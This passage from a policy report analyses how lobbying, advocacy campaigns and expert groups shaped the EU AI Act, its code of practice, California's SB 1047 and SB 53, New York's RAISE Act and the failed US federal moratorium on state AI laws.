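The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Companies with access to officials could still follow the talks. By October 2023 negotiators were considering a special tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the idea, Microsoft sent governments a position paper adapted to it. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside each institution's text.

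Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In September, fifteen industry associations publicly called for rules only for high-risk applications and none for "the underlying technology as such", according to CCIA Europe.

The talks nearly collapsed in the second week of November. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* reports that at a meeting of Council officials, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, put the act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%" in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

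Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people used AI and not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" for each model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. Authorities would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the codes. The governments also opposed a separate tier for the most powerful models.

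A few small companies had unusually good access to these governments. The French start-up Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees, but its chief lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former digital minister. The head of another French start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron and later wrote that, a week after the dinner, he heard "the highest instance of the state" announce his idea. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha argued that governments should regulate applications but not models, and the German government adopted that position.

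This is better evidence of influence than most lobbying leaves. But French and German ministers also had their own reasons to protect domestic AI companies, and may have sought out people who agreed with them. The publicity about ChatGPT that led members of the Parliament to propose new duties also made ministers want to be seen supporting the industry. In April 2023, German economy ministry officials recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the media were covering it so widely.

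The episode fits Lindblom's theory better than Olson's. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were tiny compared with Google, but they offered governments the prospect of a European AI industry. Sam Altman appealed to a similar fear of losing investment when he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew.

### What could the other side do?

Campaigners could not attend the negotiations, so they had to respond in public. More than 100 civil society organisations signed a statement against a related compromise that would let companies decide for themselves whether a system was high-risk. The Parliament's own lawyers also criticised it, but negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October. In December, during the final talks, Corporate Europe Observatory appealed to lawmakers in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) to put the public interest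 first.

Researchers supplied evidence for stricter rules. A Stanford University team checked existing models against the Parliament's draft and found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and models to comply. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten developers would fall into the proposed top tier.

AI safety groups had pushed mainly for rules on general-purpose models, but when the whole act was in danger, they had to defend it alongside digital rights groups. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that this alliance associated the safety groups with an unpopular law and that they might have done better to focus on building institutions such as Britain's. This argument about political cost does not settle whether the model rules would have survived without the groups' campaign.

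Campaigners had an ally in the Parliament, which could block the act. The Parliament's negotiators refused to accept self-regulation, and this probably did more to save the binding duties than any public letter.

### Who got what they asked for?

Governments and the Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament's June draft was the official text closest to what campaigners wanted, so it is a useful baseline.

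| Issue | Parliament's draft | Written objections | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All foundation models | Industry associations: only high-risk uses. Three governments: no separate tier | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Enforcement | Binding duties | Three governments: model cards and codes, without sanctions at first | Binding duties and fines, with a voluntary code to help companies comply |
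| Risks to rights and society | Every developer addresses them | Three governments: regulate these risks in applications | Only developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce them |
| Independent experts | Experts take part in checks | Microsoft: delete the references | Developers may do the testing themselves |
| Copyright | Developers summarise protected training data | Google and Microsoft: delete this | Developers publish a summary of training content |
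| AI-generated text | Developers disclose that AI produced it | Microsoft and Google: limit disclosure to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Marking rules also cover text |

The industry associations failed to get their central demand, that the law should not regulate models as such, and the three governments had to accept both sanctions and a second tier. But developers avoided compulsory outside checks, which negotiators had still been considering in October. Of these outcomes, this is the one the November campaign is most likely to have influenced. The US government had also pressed for looser wording, suggesting in August that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

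The compute threshold mattered most for the European companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model to reach it, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties. Mistral's chief executive called the act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's welcomed "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory goes too far in presenting the result as a major victory for large technology companies, since several of their written demands failed and a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power.

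In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing looks suspicious, but Mistral had enough to gain from weaker rules to lobby for them on its own behalf.

### Who wrote the code of practice?

The act describes model developers' duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in September 2024, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 had expressed interest but the Commission's AI Office approved nearly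 400 organisations.

Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while about 350 other organisations, including campaign groups, academics and smaller businesses, attended large online meetings. In these meetings, they needed permission to speak and could not write in a chat. They submitted questions in advance, and organisers normally took the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

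Google complained that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but a workshop with the drafters gives much more opportunity to change a text than a seat in a crowded meeting. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise, since the act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Separate meetings also had a practical justification, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. But the AI Office could still have circulated the minutes, as participants said it had promised to do.

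The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. Its own account, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a "multi-stakeholder process" led by independent experts. That description does not address the complaint about unequal access.

Several changes between the second and third drafts followed what companies had requested.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
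|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Data from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Models that reproduce protected work | A ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination. Their request was on record, and the text was then changed to be closer to it, which makes influence more plausible here than in most lobbying cases. But the companies also had leverage besides persuasion, because the code was voluntary. One civil society participant said it would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign. The US government was also pressing the Commission, which had begun to put competitiveness first.

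The two drafts also affected civil society groups differently. Loss of human oversight and nuclear dangers, which concern AI safety groups most, stayed on the compulsory list, but discrimination, a priority for digital rights groups, was dropped from it. Research that Birhane and colleagues cite found that human rights protections had become optional by the end of the process.

Some groups left in protest, including Reporters Without Borders, while others feared that leaving would make the code even weaker. On 30 April 2025, Euronews covered the investigation into privileged access in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). Two months later, as the drafting ended, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access, so publicity had not obviously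 made the process more open.

European businesses called for the rules to be postponed in two public letters, one signed by dozens of start-ups and the other by a coalition that included Mistral, Siemens Energy and Mercedes-Benz, as BeBeez reported. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, and published the code on 10 July 2025.

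Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code of practice. Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the AI Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

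### What did the 2026 Omnibus delay?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to AI and data protection law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies would otherwise have had to meet some of them from August 2026.

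The postponement covers high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but not the duties of model developers. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, as planned. So the companies that had asked for a general pause got one for high-risk uses but not for frontier models. The Commission said technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Politics may also have played a part, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the heaviest model rules affect a few developers, most of them American.

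One change did concern products built on frontier models. Under the act, developers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The Commission and the Parliament both wanted to delay the deadline for complying, the Commission to 2 February 2027 and the Parliament to 2 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Another part of the package could strengthen oversight. The Commission wanted its AI Office to supervise systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Governments accepted much of this but wanted national authorities to keep control in policing, border management, the courts and finance, according to a Council announcement that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, republished. In April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) listed the division of powers among the points still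 open in its talks with the Parliament.

Civil society groups campaigned against the whole package. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) rejected the idea that Europe had to choose between regulation and innovation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying positions. This comparison shows how far the companies got what they wanted, but not whether their lobbying was the cause.

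Stieffatre reported in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* that governments moved towards a stricter text than the Commission's. Campaigners can welcome that, but the reports on the amendments do not connect them to the campaigns, and governments were also protecting their own authorities' powers.

### What can civil society do about enforcement?

Preparations for this stage began soon after the act passed. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, published in August 2024, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues set out a plan for campaigners and the foundations that fund them. They recommended seeking seats on the act's advisory forum, nominating experts in fundamental rights to its scientific panel, and preparing test cases for the courts. They also wanted researchers to draw up their own list of systemic risks and identify models that posed them, so that campaigners would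 not have to rely on developers' assessments.

These positions matter because campaigners have few formal powers over model developers. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the act, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain about its developer to the Commission's AI Office, but campaign groups do not. The scientific panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

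Iwańska and colleagues did not want every group to have an equal part in this work. They shared the Bletchley protesters' worry that existential risk distracts from present harms, and asked funders to take that worry into account. They also asked funders to support any group that won a seat on the forum or the panel. During the drafting of the code, many civil society organisations had relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

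## Why did US states pass frontier AI laws after California's first attempt failed?

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Famous scientists and film stars had supported SB 1047, and most polls had shown public support for it, so its failure is hard to explain if publicity gets laws passed.

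### What did SB 1047 demand?

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, more than anyone was thought to have spent on a model at the time. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed, defined this mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. Outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year from 2026, and a new state board would have overseen the rules.

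Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement Rishi Sunak had quoted the year before. The others were Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy, and the youth organisation Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped write the bill and also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety.

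Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the service workers' union SEIU California and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported California's first bill. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in its favour, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Some had a personal interest in the bill's whistleblower protections. More than 125 Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, then urged Governor Newsom to sign it (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The sponsors also reported 4,000 calls to the governor's office and 7,000 signatures on a petition.

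Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's. The start-up investor Y Combinator hired another lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, in its first formal lobbying in California. AI researchers were divided. Faculty and students at the University of California and elsewhere signed a statement calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" (quoted in CalChamber, 2024).

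Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi followed a day later. The American Prospect calculated that the letter's first three signatories had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose associations opposed the bill, a total that includes donations from the companies' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would have had reason to listen to these companies even without the money.

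The sponsors had followed Schattschneider's advice to the weaker side by drawing more people into the fight. But some of the most powerful people who joined opposed them, which is the risk he had warned about.

### Did the amendments win anyone over?

Anthropic criticised the bill in the summer of 2024 and asked for changes. The legislature passed it with some of them (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Among other changes, legislators replaced a planned regulatory agency with a smaller board. Anthropic then came close to endorsing the bill, writing that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and Musk endorsed it.

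Other opponents still opposed the bill after it was amended. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and a group of other organisations accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but said the basic fault remained, because the bill still regulated how companies developed models. The California Chamber of Commerce said in *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair it. Amendments can't satisfy an opponent who objects to the whole idea, and they may disappoint supporters. A Brookings (2024) commentary argued that misrepresentations of the bill had influenced its final amendment, so legislators may also have made concessions to fix problems that didn't exist.

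Wiener still had the votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1, and it approved the final text by 30 to 9. The decision then rested with the governor, which helped opponents who had contacts in his office.

### Why did the polls disagree?

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter AI rules, polled Californians several times and found majority support for the bill each time. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision that showed the opposite.

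| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | Not given |
| AIPI with a critic of the bill, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

Most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) first told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years (the state has about 18 million). The next question said that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. It did not mention any danger from AI, or that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no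 one is authoring".

AIPI's late-August question, by contrast, was worded in the bill's favour. It described safety tests, and liability for companies that caused a catastrophe after failing to take precautions, which few people would oppose. AIPI therefore wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording, which includes a case for each side. But the opponents' case in that question was about open-source AI and concentrated power, and left out the claim that the bill would drive away jobs, which the Chamber evidently thought was the most persuasive.

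Support also shrank as respondents heard more. In the September poll, 62 percent supported the bill at first and 25 percent opposed it. After reading further arguments, 54 percent agreed more with its supporters and 28 percent with its opponents. After respondents learned which public figures were on each side, the split was 48 to 33 percent. Most Californians who were told about the bill in neutral terms probably favoured it, but few would have held that view strongly. AIPI acknowledged that voters paid less attention to AI than to other issues. Newsom had little reason to fear losing votes over a veto.

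### Why did Newsom veto it?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a state law might be necessary. But he had three main objections to the bill. It covered only large, expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". Its requirements did not depend on whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. It was also not based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do.

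Governor Newsom's first objection can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because he later signed SB 53, which has the same weakness. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, reserves most of its duties for large companies, and ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting.

The bill's opponents had access to Newsom and had made arguments similar to his, but he may have agreed with them before anyone lobbied him. At a technology conference in mid-September, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This fits Lindblom's theory that officials protect investment without much persuasion. If that happened here, it is hard to tell how much the friendly lobbyists influenced his decision.

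### How did SB 53 become law?

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help the state design better rules. He later convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment. Li had published an article against SB 1047 while it was being debated, so it was hard for opponents to dismiss the group as campaigners for the bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation.

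SB 53 began as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the disclosure and reporting duties in July, after the report. Economic Security California Action and Encode were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project joined them in place of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

Legislators narrowed the bill in early September by dropping the audits and cutting the maximum fine. They also made changes that attracted less notice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Developers no longer have to publish assessments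 of models they use internally, although they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers most kinds of incident only if somebody has already been hurt.

Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after these amendments. In its letter, the company praised disclosure rules and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The act partly meets this request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules that are at least as strict, but not European ones.

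When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California credited the working group in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and quoted its leaders, who said the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. The office also criticised the federal government for failing to pass its own AI law.

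| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual outside audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Published safety framework, reports on new models and incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, Musk endorsed it | Anthropic supported it, and no frontier developer registered opposition in its own name |
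| Experts | Publicly divided | The governor's own working group |
| Visibility | Celebrities, rival polls, letters from members of Congress | No comparable celebrity campaign or contest of polls |
| Outcome | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |

### What did OpenAI demand from its critics?

While legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a demand for documents, including his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about its restructuring.

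OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk was behind its campaign. Calvin replied that Musk had not funded Encode, which had also criticised Musk's own AI company. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics of its policies. Johnston also denied any connection with Musk.

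OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about money, since a rival secretly paying for a campaign is relevant to both a court and the public. That is a much weaker reason to ask for messages to legislators. Donation records would have shown whether Musk was funding the campaign, without revealing how the sponsor of a bill was negotiating over it.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and they probably brought Encode more news coverage than the bill itself had. But a group with a few employees has to pay lawyers to respond to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it may hesitate to criticise that company again. Researchers would have no way to count the campaigns that groups never started for this reason.

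### Which difference explains the result?

Public pressure is the weakest explanation. It was greater in 2024, when supporters had more celebrities, more polls and a more visible fight, and they lost. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, still described SB 53 as the subject of intense debate, so the second bill also drew attention. The comparison suggests that coverage and majority support are not enough when a governor can veto a bill with little political risk.

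A split in the industry can't explain the result alone either, because the industry was already split in 2024, when Anthropic came close to endorsing SB 1047 and Musk endorsed it. The bigger change was that OpenAI, Google and Meta no longer fought publicly. They had less reason to, since the later bill required less of them.

Political cover from experts mattered more. Hinton and Bengio are more famous than the leaders of the working group, but Newsom had not chosen them, and other experts contradicted them. The working group's 2025 report let him support a law by the same legislator whose earlier bill he had vetoed, without appearing to reverse himself. The report did not determine the law's contents, since legislators went against its advice on outside evaluation and on thresholds based on company size.

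The most convincing explanation is that the later legislation was weaker. It left out the provisions that could have delayed a release or cost a developer serious money, which also explains Anthropic's firmer support and the larger companies' restraint. A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to its heavier duties.

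This comparison covers only two bills and one governor, though, and much else changed between the bills. The federal government also became less likely to regulate AI after Donald Trump returned to office. Newsom had said in his veto message that a California law might be justified if Congress did nothing, and that argument was stronger a year later. Nobody can tell whether he would have signed SB 53 in 2024, or SB 1047 if the working group had approved it.

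The first campaign may also have influenced the second law. Without it, Newsom would have had no bill to veto and probably no reason to appoint the working group whose advice shaped SB 53. This chain of events is better documented than most in AI policy, and it shows that a campaign can fail to achieve its goal and still get its subject onto a government's agenda.

Leicht was more pessimistic in December 2024. He thought SB 1047 had left an organised opposition that would be more effective next time, because its members now knew one another and which arguments worked. He noted that many critics had kept opposing the bill even after substantial concessions, and suggested that advocates should have waited until the dangers were more tangible. SB 53 still passed within ten months, but the long list of concessions is roughly what one would expect if the opposition was as strong as he thought.

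### Did New York and Illinois go further?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its main sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress the industry spent money to oppose. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

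Trade associations and investors lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it until December. She proposed replacing much of the text with California's. After negotiations with the sponsors, she signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the following year. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

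New York's changes moved the law towards what the industry wanted, but Hochul demanded them herself, and companies also gain from having the same rules in two states. SB 53 made her choice easier because she could point to a text that a Democratic governor had signed and a leading developer had endorsed. Without it, she would have had to defend her own compromise and might have vetoed the bill. California's law therefore helped New York pass its own and probably limited how strict it could be.

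Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit of developers, which the other two laws do not. This matters because a published safety framework is the company's own account, and under SB 53 the main check on that account is an employee willing to report a breach.

### What happened to audits in California?

On 9 September 2026, a year after audits were removed from SB 53, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state credential for organisations that check AI systems. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors who assess compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from 2029. It bars them from evaluating their own earlier work and from taking on a client if a financial interest would probably impair their judgement.

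CBS News' headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Neither law makes a developer undergo an audit as a condition of doing business, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, even though Bauer-Kahan said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". A company that chooses to be audited may reduce its legal liability if its system causes harm.

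McNerney said that SB 813 carried out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group, according to La Nación's *las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*. Newsom mentioned concerns raised by recent AI incidents. Both bills dated from 2025, so those incidents did not inspire them but may have helped them pass. The incidents may also explain why, on 18 September, Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's laws. His order raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability.

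### Is industry support a success or a dilution?

When OpenAI or Anthropic supports a bill, it may mean that advocates have changed what companies regard as acceptable, but it could equally mean that the bill now requires little of them. A company loses little by supporting voluntary audits, and can even gain if the audits reduce its liability. Support for compulsory audits would be stronger evidence that companies' views had changed, because the company would be giving up the right to refuse.

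By Anthropic's account, SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers were already doing, but a developer that breaks its published framework now faces a fine. The law also lets the state demand incident reports for the first time and gives some employees new protection. Advocates had asked for stronger versions of these measures in 2024.

Advocates did not win the powers to stop a dangerous model or require outsiders to check it. Gramsci would have expected this, since he argued that a leading group can make concessions that leave its control of production intact. New York's changes followed the same pattern. Gramsci's theory fits less well with Governor Newsom's order of September 2026, which raises the possibility of putting verifiers inside the laboratories, but Newsom has so far only asked for advice on that.

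## What has advocacy achieved in the US Congress?

California, New York and Illinois could write frontier AI laws only because Congress had not stopped them. It came close in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Campaigners helped to get that clause removed in the Senate. In 2026 many of the same groups asked Congress for binding federal rules, but it had passed none by early December.

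### How did the ten-year moratorium fail?

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium in May 2025 to the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Republicans could pass a budget bill without Democratic votes, because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said two weeks later that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

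Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not comply with dozens of different state laws. CCIA later counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the moratorium.

The clause's opponents otherwise had little in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, followed by 260 state legislators and then 17 Republican governors. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups, the Teamsters union, and AI safety groups such as Encode also opposed the clause. Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his podcast. In the *New York Times*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year moratorium too blunt an instrument.

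This variety helped with the press, because different outlets could cover the part that interested their audiences. Few people had noticed the clause in a bill of about a thousand pages, but by June it was a story about children, musicians' voices, states' rights and a Republican who regretted her vote. The opponents also didn't have to agree on how to regulate AI, since they only wanted the Senate to leave the states alone.

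Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to have a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so they could lose only three votes. This gave a few doubters a lot of power.

One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on 29 June on a five-year version that exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless these placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use that phrase to defeat the laws the deal was supposed to exempt. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed deleting the whole clause. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

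### Was it the campaign or the senators' own interests?

The vote makes opposition to the clause look broader than it was. Blackburn's decision to abandon her deal with Cruz was decisive. Cruz himself then voted to delete the clause, and most of the Republicans who joined him had been ready to pass a bill that contained it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn had her own reasons to oppose the moratorium. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, Nashville's music industry cared about the law, and she was about to run for governor. She had also spent years on a bill to protect children online. She might have opposed the moratorium even if no campaign group had contacted her.

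But the compromise was designed to protect Tennessee's law and she had accepted it, so these interests don't explain why she changed her mind within a day. When she withdrew, she said the wording was not acceptable to the people who most needed the protections, which was the critics' complaint. Cruz told the Senate that "outside interests" had opposed the deal. He had a reason to blame someone else, but his account agrees with hers.

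Senators' interests in their own states' laws probably explain why the ten-year version was in trouble, and advocacy explains more of why the five-year version also failed. Much of the credit belongs to attorneys general and governors, who are not part of civil society. A Republican senator may listen to 17 Republican governors more readily than to an AI safety group. The record doesn't show whether state officials or advocacy groups persuaded her.

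### Preemption after the vote

The victory did not last long. Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules, China Exports, Youth Safety Lead Year-End Tech Agenda* (2025) listed overriding state AI laws among the disputes facing Congress that December. House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea after similar opposition.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a team solely to challenge states' AI laws. He also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules, much as Cruz had proposed. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where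 the two conflict. EPIC told the commission that it had no such authority.

EPIC may be right about the law, but the administration can pressure states without winning in court. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any judge had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Musk's xAI. Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have added to his reasons for replacing it.

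In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which resembled California's SB 53, had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though CCIA, a tech trade group, had asked him to veto it.

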